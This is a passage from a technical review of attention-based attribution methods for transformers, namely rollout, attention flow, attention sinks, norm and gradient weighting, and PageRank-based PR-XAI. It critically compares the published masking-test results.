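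PageRank can also run on the layered graph, where what it measures depends on where walks restart. If every restart goes to the chosen position in the top layer, walks can reach the input only after L steps. Each input token's PageRank is then its rollout score times a constant, so the damping factor doesn't affect the ranking (own derivation). If restarts are uniform over all nodes, many walks begin at other positions or in lower layers, so the ranking no longer reflects only the position from which the output is read. The choice of restart matters for methods such as PR-XAI, a layered form of PageRank covered in the section on masking tests.

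### The first tests of rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema trained their model from scratch on the verb-number task described earlier. The model had six layers with eight heads each and no causal mask. They read its prediction from a special marker called CLS, and it was right 96% of the time. For 2,000 test sentences, they compared the attention scores of CLS with the results of their word-by-word ablation, which they call blank-out. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

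| Average correlation | Blank-out, layer 1 | Blank-out, layer 3 | Blank-out, layer 6 | Gradients, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

At the top layer, rollout and flow match the ablation far better than raw attention. But raw attention in the first layer, before any mixing, matches it almost as well as either method does at the top. For this task, the results don't establish that following attention through six layers is better than using the first layer's attention matrix alone.

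In layer 1, rollout and flow differ from raw attention only by the identity term, which halves the weight of every token except the special marker CLS and so leaves the order of those tokens unchanged. If the raw scores are averages over the same heads, the drop from 0.69 to 0.32 can come only from CLS moving up the ranking (own inference). Whether a ranking includes special markers can therefore affect the outcome as much as the choice of method.

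The advantage nearly disappeared in a second model, DistilBERT, which is a smaller version of BERT. Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with the model's gradients on 100 sentences from SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts. The correlations at the last layer were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 across sentences.

### Which game do the Shapley values describe?

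*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) gave a theoretical argument for preferring flow. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. If the players join a group one by one, a player's Shapley value is the amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins, averaged over all possible orders. It is the only way to divide the whole payoff that gives nothing to a player who never changes it, gives interchangeable players equal shares, and gives each player the sum of their separate shares when two games are added together.

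For a language model, the players could be input tokens and the payoff could be the probability of the model's answer. Shapley values would then directly measure how much the model relies on each token, because each value averages the effects of many ablations. But n tokens form 2ⁿ groups, so exact calculation is usually impractical.

In their theorem, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky avoid this computation by using a different payoff, the total flow through one layer of the attention graph. They compute the flow once, on the complete graph, and define a group's payoff as the sum of the flows through its members. Adding a token to any group therefore raises the payoff by that token's flow, so its Shapley value equals its flow.

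This is correct, but the same is true of any list of numbers. If each token is given a random score and a group's payoff is defined as the sum of its members' scores, the random scores are the Shapley values of that game. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022), which extends attention flow to decoders, calls its own version of the correspondence trivial.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also argue that raw attention and rollout cannot be Shapley values of any game. Their argument assumes that when a token is absent, the attention it received passes to the other tokens. But their proof for flow assumes that each token's flow stays fixed when other tokens are absent. Under that assumption, rollout scores would also be Shapley values (own observation).

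A less trivial game would recompute the flow for each group of tokens. In the three-token example, adding a would raise the total flow by 0.6 if a joined first, by 0.1 if only r was already there, by 0.5 if only b was, and by nothing if both were, because the flow could reach them instead. The average increase over all orders is 0.30, which equals a's rollout score only because of the weights in this example. This game would still describe the graph rather than the model, which never reroutes content around a missing token in this way.

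Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that their result holds only for total flow, which they say reflects the model's confidence but not whether its prediction is correct. The connection to confidence is doubtful, because the total is always 1 if all flow starts from a single position at the top. The weights leaving that position sum to 1, so the flow can't be larger, and the rollout walk is a valid flow of that size (own derivation). The payoff is therefore the same whether the model is 51% or 99% confident.

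### What Generalized Attention Flow changed

The total flow is fixed, but it can often be divided among the tokens in more than one way. In the example, r's position after layer 1 must pass on 0.5, and its links to the input tokens r and a can each carry all of it. Sending it all to either token gives the same total, so token a's share can be anything from 0 to 0.6, and token a can rank first or last.

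In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) point out that such scores cannot be Shapley values, because a game has only one set of Shapley values. They built each graph twice, once with its links reversed. The maximum total was the same both times, but the flows and the token scores differed for every sentence they tried. Abnar and Zuidema's method avoids this problem by computing a separate maximum for each token, though those maxima can include the same capacity more than once, and in the example they add up to 1.6.

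To obtain a single answer, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a log barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as the flow on a link approaches zero or the link's capacity. With F for the total flow, f for the flow on a link and u for its capacity, they minimise

−F − μ Σ [log f + log(u − f)],

where the sum covers all links and μ is a small positive number. The penalty makes the function strictly convex, like a bowl with one lowest point, so there is only one solution. A smaller μ brings the total closer to the true maximum. Their proof that the resulting scores are Shapley values still defines the payoff by a flow that they compute once, so the objection to the original game applies here as well.

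Their other change, which bears more directly on reliance, is to use capacities based on gradients in addition to attention weights. These gradients measure how much the chosen output would rise if a given attention weight increased slightly. They set negative values to zero. Because these capacities depend on the output, two classifiers that share an encoder can get different rankings.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht tested the scores on five text-classification datasets. They masked the top-ranked 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the tokens and averaged the drop in the predicted label's probability. This measure is similar to comprehensiveness, and higher is better. For comparison, the table includes integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one.

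| Average fall in probability | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Flow, attention | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Flow, gradient | 0.412 | 0.491 | 0.396 | 0.421 | 0.366 |
| Flow, attention × gradient | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.350 | 0.409 | 0.434 | 0.393 |

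When capacity is based on attention alone, flow does slightly better than raw attention on four of the five datasets, and rollout does worse on four. Multiplying attention by its gradient improves the result on all five, most on the IMDB film reviews. Since all three versions of flow use the barrier, the improvement must come from the gradients and not from having a unique solution. Two methods outside the table still do better on Yelp. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht suggest that slang and typing errors in the reviews are the reason, but do not test this.

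### Early tokens in deep causal models

All these experiments used encoders. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in a decoder, both rollout and flow favour early tokens. They recommend first correcting for how many positions can attend to each token.

Wu and colleagues explain the bias by counting paths. Under a causal mask, each step of a path either stays at the same token or moves to an earlier one. Through t + 1 layers, C(t + x, x) paths connect a position to the token x places before it. With three layers, token 5 has 3 paths to token 4 but 15 to token 1. Early tokens therefore accumulate weight even if no single layer gives them more weight than other tokens.

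Many models counteract this by making attention weaken with distance. One method, a decay mask, subtracts m from a token's score for each place between it and the attending token, so within one layer the nearest tokens have the advantage. Across layers, the number of paths pulls the other way. Wu and colleagues show that the combined weight is roughly proportional to C(t + x, x)e^(−mx), which is largest at a distance of

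x = t / (eᵐ − 1).

At m = 0.1, each additional layer moves this peak about 9.5 tokens further back. So a head may give the most weight to recent tokens in every layer, while rollout over those layers ranks much earlier tokens highest.

Wu and colleagues also found the bias in the behaviour of small trained models. They gave attention-only networks sequences of eight labelled items followed by a query, and trained them to output the label of the item that matched the query. The position of the match was random in training, but at test time the networks were more accurate when the match came early. This gap grew with depth under every positional scheme tested. A rollout's preference for early tokens may therefore partly reflect the model's real reliance on them. However, neither these networks nor the theory included residual connections.

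Herasimchyk and colleagues add residual connections back and let their strength vary by layer. They estimate how much of a layer's output comes from attention and from its input by comparing the lengths of the two vectors. If attention's share shrinks fast enough with depth that its sum over all layers is finite, later tokens keep some weight even in an infinitely deep stack; otherwise, all the weight moves to the first token.

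They then compared three versions of rollout with gradients in ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. For each position, they averaged its influence on the next-token prediction over many texts. They then measured how far the weight in each rollout would have to move, as a fraction of the text's length, to match these averages. Over 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance was 0.62 without residual connections, 0.60 with the usual half-and-half mixture and 0.09 with the measured mixture.

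The standard identity term thus did almost nothing to correct rollout's positional error in these decoders. The third version fit well, but the comparison used averages over many texts, and for five of the ten models the rollout used no content, only the causal mask, a fixed distance penalty and the measured mixture. The good fit therefore doesn't show that this version can find the important words in a particular prompt.

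### Replacing attention weights with measured contributions

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) keeps rollout's multiplication but replaces the attention weights. Its method, ALTI, splits the output vector of a layer's attention block into one part for each input position, plus a constant. Each part includes the effect of the value vectors, the combination of heads, the residual connection and the normalisation step that follows. ALTI then measures the distance between each part and the complete output vector as the sum of absolute differences between their components. The closer a part is to the complete vector, the larger its contribution, and parts beyond a certain distance count as zero. The contributions to each position sum to 1, so they can replace Â in the rollout formula.

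Ferrando and colleagues tested the result by deleting tokens and measuring comprehensiveness, where higher is better, and sufficiency, where lower is better. For BERT on SST-2, rollout scored 0.074 on comprehensiveness and 0.270 on sufficiency, while ALTI scored 0.317 and 0.044. Both methods multiply one matrix per layer, so the difference comes from what the matrices contain.

They also used the verb-number dataset on which Abnar and Zuidema had obtained a correlation of 0.71. In a fine-tuned BERT, rollout had a comprehensiveness score of 0.108, the lowest of the eight methods compared, while ALTI scored 0.372. Rollout's early success on this task therefore did not extend to a larger, pretrained model.

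Ferrando later worked with Elena Voita on *Information Flow Routes* (2024), which presents a method for interpreting language models automatically. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht cite it for the idea of a graph whose nodes are tokens and whose links are the model's computations, which need not be attention weights.

ALTI measures how much each token contributes to the vector that a classifier reads, but not which parts of that vector the classifier uses.

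## Experiments on whether attention weight tracks influence

ALTI's advantage over rollout came from replacing the attention weights, which casts doubt on every graph that uses those weights as links. If a large weight often has little effect on the output, a centrality measure built on the weights will rank the wrong tokens highly, even if it handles paths well. Researchers first argued over this in 2019, using recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry a running state. Later work on transformers found that much of the weight goes to tokens that contribute almost nothing.

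### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied networks with a BiLSTM, a recurrent encoder that processes the text in both directions and produces one hidden state per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these states, and a classifier makes its prediction from that average. They kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. When they shuffled each text's weights 100 times, the median change in the prediction was often small, even where one word had held most of the attention. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but change the classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one film review, the original attention was on "waste". The adversarial weights shifted it to "was", and the predicted probability of a favourable review stayed at 0.01.

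They then compared attention with gradients and with the effect of leaving out one word at a time, using Kendall's rank correlation, which has the same scale as Spearman's. On IMDB film reviews, attention had an average correlation of 0.37 with the gradients and about 0.30 with the leave-one-out scores. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. Much of the mismatch therefore seems to come from the recurrent encoder, which mixes each word's content with that of its neighbours before the model computes attention.

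Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. In one group of recurrent models, the last attention layer assigns a weight to each sentence. In 8% to 12% of documents, depending on the dataset, zeroing the highest weight changed the decision but zeroing a random one did not. In 84% to 90%, neither changed it. Redundancy partly explains this, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

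Serrano and Smith also removed items from the top of a ranking until the model's decision changed. Ranking by attention usually took fewer removals than a random order. But in every model with an encoder, the number of texts where ranking by gradient took fewer removals than ranking by attention was at least 1.6 times the number where it took more. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

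In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen adversarial weights separately for each text, without training a network to produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to copy the original predictions while using different attention weights. They also tested whether the resulting weights helped a simpler classifier that processes each word without its context. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

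| Model and source of weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, uniform attention | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word by word, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word, weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word, weights from the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

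The original weights helped the simple classifier on all four datasets, so they contain information about which words matter. The adversary's weights made the classifier much worse on SST and IMDB and matched the originals only on the anemia records. Adversarial networks existed, but their attention differed less from the original than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped two further datasets of news texts because uniform attention lowered the score by less than 0.01, and a model that doesn't need attention can't show whether attention explains anything.

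However, they found the correlation results convincing. Those results matter more for ranking tokens than the adversarial ones, because a poor match with leave-one-out scores is direct evidence that the actual weights are misleading. Finding a different set of weights that would have given the same answer doesn't show that.

### How much carries over to transformers

None of these experiments tested the self-attention inside a transformer, and Serrano and Smith warn that it may behave differently. In a BiLSTM, the recurrent encoder moves information between words, and attention only sets the weights for averaging the encoder's outputs. A transformer uses attention in every layer and has no other way to move information between positions, so the finding that shuffling the weights barely matters doesn't carry over. The problem of mixed hidden states still applies, because a transformer's later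 layers also take mixed states as input.

The choice of task may also have exaggerated the early results. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) found that attention made little difference to performance when classifying single texts, and warned against extending conclusions from that task to translation or to inference between sentences. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train adversaries for question answering and inference but failed to produce different attention. This failure is weak evidence that no such adversaries exist, since a better training method might find them.

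In transformers, too, gradients seem to select tokens better than attention does. For *AdapLeR*, Modarressi, Mohebbi and Pilehvar (2022) trained small predictors to estimate gradient-based scores in BERT and dropped low-scoring tokens layer by layer. On a hate-speech dataset, their model was 4.7 times as fast as BERT and 68.6% accurate, while PoWER-BERT, which selects tokens by attention, was 2.7 times as fast and 66.9% accurate. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection method, because AdapLeR also adapts the number of tokens to each input. Modarressi and colleagues also report fewer false positives against human annotations, but agreement with annotators measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

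More recently, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions that forbid a word, comparing cases in which a language model obeyed with cases in which it used the word anyway. Where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.012 in successes and 0.011 in failures, and "Do not" received 0.006 in both. Attention to the instruction therefore did not separate the two outcomes. These weights are averaged over all heads, though, which could hide a few heads that behaved differently.

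### A large weight on a short vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output at position i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ A(i, j) f(xⱼ).

Here f(xⱼ) is token j's value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. Token j contributes A(i, j) f(xⱼ), and Kobayashi and colleagues measure the size of this contribution by its norm, or length.

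Suppose a head reads an opening marker and the words "good" and "not", and the vectors have only two components (own example):

| Token | Weight | Transformed vector | Contribution | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 0.80 | (−0.1, 0) | (−0.08, 0) | 0.08 |
| good | 0.15 | (2, 0) | (0.30, 0) | 0.30 |
| not | 0.05 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.15) | 0.15 |

The head's output is (0.22, 0.15). The marker has 16 times the weight of "not" but contributes about half as much.

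Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT puts a separator marker, SEP, at the end of each paragraph, and earlier researchers had noticed that it receives very large weights. The rank correlation between SEP's weight and the length of its transformed vector was −0.69, so the two largely cancel out. The correlation was −0.34 for the marker CLS, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. The cancellation therefore occurs mainly for markers and punctuation, since weight and length are almost uncorrelated for ordinary words.

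Rarer words also had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length, compared with 0.06 between rarity and attention weight. In a separate German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues matched each English word with the German word that had the highest score. In the best layer, scoring by norm instead of weight reduced the error rate from 29.8% to 25.0%. They measured errors against human word alignments, so this result is also about plausibility.

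Norms don't measure direction. Two long contributions that point in opposite directions cancel each other, and a long contribution has no effect if later layers don't use its direction.

### Attention sinks

In decoders, the most extreme case of this mismatch is usually the first token. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" for tokens that attract much of the attention regardless of their meaning. When a text is too long for a model's memory and the model keeps only a window of recent tokens, it performs poorly once the first tokens are dropped. Keeping those few tokens as well prevents most of the decline. Others had seen similar patterns earlier and called them "null attention" or, in BERT, a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing.

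Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count a head as having a sink if the first token receives more than 0.3 of the attention on average. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads had a sink on natural text and 91% had one on random tokens, so the sink doesn't depend on meaning. When the input was one token repeated, the share fell to zero. All positions then have the same hidden vector, so each looks like a first token and the attention spreads out among them.

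Gu and colleagues also found that, from an early layer on, the first token's hidden vector is far longer than those of other tokens, but its key and value vectors are unusually short. Its key still gets high scores because it points in nearly the same direction as most queries. The first token thus adds a roughly constant score, which Gu and colleagues compare to a bias term, and contributes little through its value. They attribute the sink at least partly to the softmax, which forces a head's weights to sum to 1 even when no token is relevant. No sinks appeared when they trained models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention that lacks this constraint.

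Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, ask what models gain from attention sinks. Each layer mixes information between positions, and too much mixing makes the vectors hard to tell apart. A head that attends to a sink mixes in very little. In Gemma 7B, one first-layer head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the opening marker, whose value vector is the shortest. When they changed a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model if they had removed the opening marker. They expected larger models to need stronger sinks, and in Llama 3.1 405B about 80% of heads had one.

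In their theory, a final vector's response to an input token is at most a constant times a sum over paths, where each path's weight is the product of its attention weights. Rollout adds up similar products, so the theory bears on it too. Because the sum gives only an upper limit, a token with weak paths can have only a small effect, but one with strong paths may have a large effect or none. The theory also leaves out the effect that changing a token has on the attention weights themselves.

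Sinks can occur away from the start of the input. In the translation model NLLB-200, *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found them on language tags and punctuation, wherever these occur. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work that found them on uninformative patches of images. Sinks also differ between recent language models. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) found that GPT-OSS required a different measure and that Qwen3.6 has no single layer at which a lasting sink forms. A rule that always discards the first token will miss some sinks.

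### Little information, but not useless

Deleting the sink can change a head's output substantially, even when the sink's short value vector contributes almost nothing to that output. In the example above, setting the marker's value vector to zero but keeping its weight moves the output from (0.22, 0.15) to (0.30, 0.15), a shift of 0.08. If the marker is removed from the input instead, the softmax divides its weight among the other tokens. "Good" then gets 0.75 and "not" gets 0.25, so the output becomes (1.50, 0.75), a shift of 1.41, which is nearly 18 times as large (own calculation).

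Researchers have tried both interventions on real models. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) set the first token's value vector to zero in all heads and found only a negligible drop on a range of benchmarks. Doing so only in heads with strong sinks left performance unchanged or slightly improved it. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) altered the keys of sink tokens to redirect attention to other tokens in models that process sound and video, and performance fell.

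The sink's value vector may still affect predictions. In Llama-8B, *Contribution Weights* (2026) gradually shrank it to zero in the layers with sinks, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rose steadily. This can be consistent with the benchmark result, because small changes in the predicted probabilities can raise perplexity without changing any answers. *Contribution Weights* attributes the effect to the vector's direction, because it points slightly away from the value vectors of content words. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found the same slight opposition across many models, and found that the sink vectors were short.

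Even so, a sink at the first position cannot encode information about the rest of the prompt, because under a causal mask that position attends only to itself. If every prompt opens with the same marker, the marker's vectors are the same for every prompt. *BOS Summary* mentions a recent argument that sinks encode global information that shapes the output, but for an opening marker that information must be the same for all inputs. Relying on a token can mean that the output changes when the token is absent or when it is replaced by a different one. For a sink, these effects can differ. The output may change a lot if the token is absent, but little if another token takes over its role.

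### What a sink does to PageRank

When tokens are ranked by incoming attention, a sink mainly inflates its own score. PageRank also passes that score on to the tokens the sink attends to. In a decoder, a sink at the first token attends only to itself, so the error doesn't reach other tokens. In an encoder, or when the sink comes later in the text, the error spreads to the other tokens it attends to.

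Suppose an encoder reads a separator s and three words, a, b and c. Each word attends to s with weight 0.7. The remaining 0.3 goes to b for words a and c, and to c for word b. The separator attends to a with weight 0.6 and to b and c with weight 0.2 each. The table uses α = 0.85 and uniform restarts, and all figures were calculated for this report.

| Score | s | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
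| Incoming attention | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| PageRank | 0.397 | 0.240 | 0.206 | 0.157 |
| PageRank, s deleted, rows rescaled | – | 0.050 | 0.486 | 0.464 |
| PageRank, s deleted, its share restarts | – | 0.248 | 0.401 | 0.351 |
| PageRank, links scaled by vector length | 0.171 | 0.125 | 0.378 | 0.327 |

PageRank ranks *a* above *b*, although no word attends to *a*. Almost all of *a*'s score comes from the separator *s*, which scores high only because it is a sink. Removing *s* from the final ranking would not fix this, because *a* would still rank first among the words.

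### Dropping sinks, scaling by norms and weighting by gradients

Deleting the sink from the graph before the walk puts b first, but rescaling the rows then treats all heads as equally active. A head that gives 98% of its attention to the sink is doing almost nothing, yet its remaining 2% would count as much as the full attention of an active head. Restarting the walk whenever it would move to the sink avoids this. The order in the example stays the same, but the gaps are smaller.

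One also has to find the sinks first. In NLLB-200 they are particular types of token, so a filter can remove them by identity. In a decoder without an opening marker, the sink may be the first word of the prompt, which could also be important for its content. In BERT, the classifier usually reads its input from CLS, so deleting that node would remove the position that the ranking should explain, and it makes more sense to delete only the links that lead to it.

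Deleting a sink from the model's input is riskier than deleting it from the graph because it can change the attention pattern that the ranking describes. When *VisiPruner* (2025) removed sinks from the image part of an input, about 95% of their attention moved to other sinks in the text. Methods that discard tokens from running models therefore have to treat sinks separately, as a later section explains.

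Scaling each link by the length of the transformed vector works without a list of sinks. The last row of the table assumes a length of 0.1 for s and 1 for the words, and b again comes first. Scaling also corrects for smaller differences among ordinary words. This matters because *Geometric Analysis* found that the highest attention weights are an imperfect guide to the value vectors even without the sink. With several heads, one should add a token's contributions before measuring the length of the sum, because they can cancel. But the result is the same for every output, so it can't distinguish between two classifiers that share an encoder.

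Weighting by gradients can account for the direction the output responds to. If g is the gradient of the chosen output with respect to the head's result yᵢ, the gradient with respect to a single weight A(i, j) is g · f(xⱼ). Multiplying this by the weight gives g · A(i, j)f(xⱼ), which is the part of Kobayashi and colleagues' contribution vector that points in that direction (own derivation). In the earlier example, "good" gets 0.30, the marker −0.08 and "not" zero if the output responds only to the first component, while "not" gets 0.15 and the others zero if it responds only to the second.

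This works only if the gradient treats each weight as free to change alone. If the gradient is taken with respect to the score that enters the softmax, raising one token's weight lowers all the others. For the output that responds to the first component, the marker then has a gradient of −0.256 and "good" has 0.267 (own calculation). The marker looks almost as important as the word because raising its score takes weight away from "good". Both gradients are correct, but only the gradient with respect to the weight measures what the token itself contributes.

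Gradients describe the response to tiny changes, which may differ from the effect of removing a token, and computing them takes an extra backward pass through the model. They can also be negative, so they can't be used directly as probabilities in a random walk. Setting negative values to zero, as Azarkhalili and Libbrecht did for flow, removes the tokens that count against the output, and taking absolute values treats those tokens as if they supported it.

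## Masking tests on text classifiers

Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht (2026), in *PR-XAI*, ran PageRank on attention graphs from text classifiers and tested the resulting rankings by masking tokens. Their method has three versions. PR-A weights the links by the attention weights, PR-G by their gradients and PR-AG by the product of the two, the same three choices as in Generalized Attention Flow. All three versions average over the heads, but only PR-G and PR-AG depend on the output being explained.

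The graph has the same nodes as rollout's: t(l + 1) for t tokens and l layers. With BERT's special markers, "It is cute." has six tokens, so its graph in the six-layer DistilBERT has 42 nodes. Links run only between neighbouring levels. Unlike rollout's graph, this one has no term for the residual connection, although *AttCAT* (Qiang, Pan and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that information in BERT passes through that connection three times as often as through attention.

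The walk restarts uniformly over all nodes and uses α = 0.85 throughout. Azarkhalili and colleagues justify this value by convention and with bounds on how much the scores can change when the graph changes slightly. Those bounds concern numerical stability, which even a method that gave every token the same score would have. They state a complexity of O(n l² t²) for n iterations, because the full matrix has t²(l + 1)² entries. Most of these are zero, so storing only the links would reduce this to O(n l t²) (own calculation). On SST-2, the average running time was 4.9 seconds for PR-AG, 0.9 for raw attention and 6.6 for KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by altering the input many times.

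### AOPC and log-odds

The main experiments used 12-layer BERT classifiers and the same five datasets as the tests of Generalized Attention Flow. Azarkhalili and colleagues took 1,821 sentences from SST-2 and 5,000 texts from each of the other datasets. As in those tests, they replaced the top-ranked 10% to 90% of tokens with BERT's mask token. In a second test, they masked the lowest-ranked tokens first.

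They report two measures, averaged over texts and over the nine masking levels. AOPC, short for "area over the perturbation curve", is the fall in the probability of the predicted label. The log-odds score is the logarithm of the masked probability divided by the original one, so it compares probabilities, despite its name. If masking lowers a probability from 0.90 to 0.09, the fall is 0.81 and the natural logarithm of the ratio is −2.30. If the probability drops further to 0.009, the fall grows by only 0.08, but the logarithm decreases by another 2.30. The log-odds score can therefore depend heavily on a few texts whose probability falls close to zero.

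The table gives AOPC for masking from the top, where higher is better.

| AOPC, top tokens masked | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| PR-A | 0.372 | 0.361 | 0.394 | 0.387 | 0.381 |
| PR-G | 0.365 | 0.355 | 0.406 | 0.413 | 0.372 |
| PR-AG | 0.412 | 0.380 | 0.437 | 0.443 | 0.402 |
| Best rival in the comparison | 0.405 | 0.371 | 0.443 | 0.434 | 0.396 |

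Of the methods compared with PR-AG, AttCAT performs best on SST-2 and IMDB. It multiplies each token's vector by its gradient and its attention weight, then adds up the results over the layers. Integrated gradients performs best on Amazon, and DecompX, which splits each token's vector into the parts that came from different input tokens, performs best on AG News. On Yelp, PR-AG performs worse than PartialLRP, which passes relevance scores back from the output.

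PR-AG leads on four datasets, but by no more than 0.009. Azarkhalili and colleagues report that these four leads pass a test of statistical dominance and that the result on Yelp does not. Such a test can show that a lead is consistent even when it is tiny. Differences in set-up can change the scores far more. On IMDB, AttCAT scores 0.371 here but scored 0.528 in the experiments of Qiang and colleagues, whose code Azarkhalili and colleagues adapted. That difference is 17 times PR-AG's lead over AttCAT. Qiang and colleagues deleted words instead of masking them, used 2,000 reviews and included the levels 0% and 100%.

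The comparison also omits a strong competing method, Generalized Attention Flow, which Azarkhalili and Libbrecht had published a year earlier. PR-AG scores 0.015 lower than the best version of that method on SST-2 and 0.118 lower on IMDB, but 0.004 to 0.008 higher on the other three datasets. The two studies report identical scores for the eleven other methods they both include, which suggests that their results are comparable. If they are, the claim that PR-AG outperforms the state of the art is wrong by a wide margin on IMDB.

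Masking the lowest-ranked tokens should leave the prediction mostly unchanged, so a smaller drop in probability is better. PR-AG again outperforms the other listed methods on every dataset except Yelp. Its advantage is clearest on IMDB, where the probability fell by an average of 0.012, compared with 0.026 for integrated gradients and 0.151 for raw attention.

### Where the improvement comes from

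PR-AG spreads scores through a graph and weights the links by gradients. The published scores can be used to roughly separate these two effects, because AttGrads also combines attention weights with their gradients in all layers but does not use a graph. The following averages over the five datasets were calculated for this report.

| Average AOPC | Without a graph | With PageRank |
|---|---|---|
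| Attention | 0.343 (raw attention) | 0.379 (PR-A) |
| Attention × gradient | 0.379 (AttGrads) | 0.415 (PR-AG) |

Each change adds about 0.036 on average, whichever one comes first, but the gains vary widely by dataset. Going from raw attention to PR-A adds 0.011 on Yelp and 0.080 on AG News, while going from PR-A to PR-AG adds 0.019 on IMDB and 0.056 on Amazon. Gradients help only in combination with attention on SST-2, IMDB and AG News, where PR-G scores below PR-A.

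Gradients improved the results more consistently than the graph did. When Azarkhalili and colleagues masked SST-2 sentences from the bottom of the ranking, PR-A did slightly worse than raw attention in BERT (0.191 against 0.184), DistilBERT, and RoBERTa, a BERT variant with a different training procedure. When they masked DistilBERT's input from the top, the two methods tied at 0.355 on AOPC, and raw attention had the better log-odds score. PR-AG beat PR-A in all these comparisons.

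Azarkhalili and colleagues also measured how well the classifiers performed on the masked texts. Lower F1 scores mean the method masked more of what the classifier needed.

| F1 after masking top tokens | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| PR-A | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| PR-AG | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
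| Best rival | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

On this measure, PR-AG scores best only on IMDB. KernelSHAP scores best on SST-2. Azarkhalili and colleagues suggest that words in short texts relate to one another more directly, so a method can find the important tokens without spreading scores through a graph. PR-A does worse than raw attention on every dataset except IMDB, which suggests that the graph alone usually made the results worse.

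This last comparison may be based on miscopied scores. On four of the five datasets, the published accuracy, precision, recall and F1 scores for raw attention are identical to those for Grads, a method that uses only the gradients of attention weights. Two different rankings are unlikely to produce the same sixteen scores, so at least one method's scores are probably wrong.

AttGrads' F1 score of 0.91 on Yelp is the worst in its column, since a high score means that masking the tokens barely affected the classifier. Azarkhalili and colleagues instead explain the loss on Yelp by treating this score as evidence that direct gradients carry a stronger signal on this dataset. They also suggest that Yelp reviews mix praise with complaints and heavily qualify their judgements, which may be right, but they did not test this.

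### A symmetric graph and a missing control

The printed algorithm for building the graph puts each layer's matrix in one block and its transpose in the mirror-image block. Every link therefore has the same weight in both directions before the rows are rescaled to sum to 1. As explained earlier, an undamped walk on such a graph ranks nodes only by weighted degree.

For PR-A, each layer's attention matrix contributes two amounts to a token's total degree: the attention the token gives, which is always 1, and the attention it receives. Over all its nodes, the token's degree is

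l + (its incoming attention, summed over the l layers).

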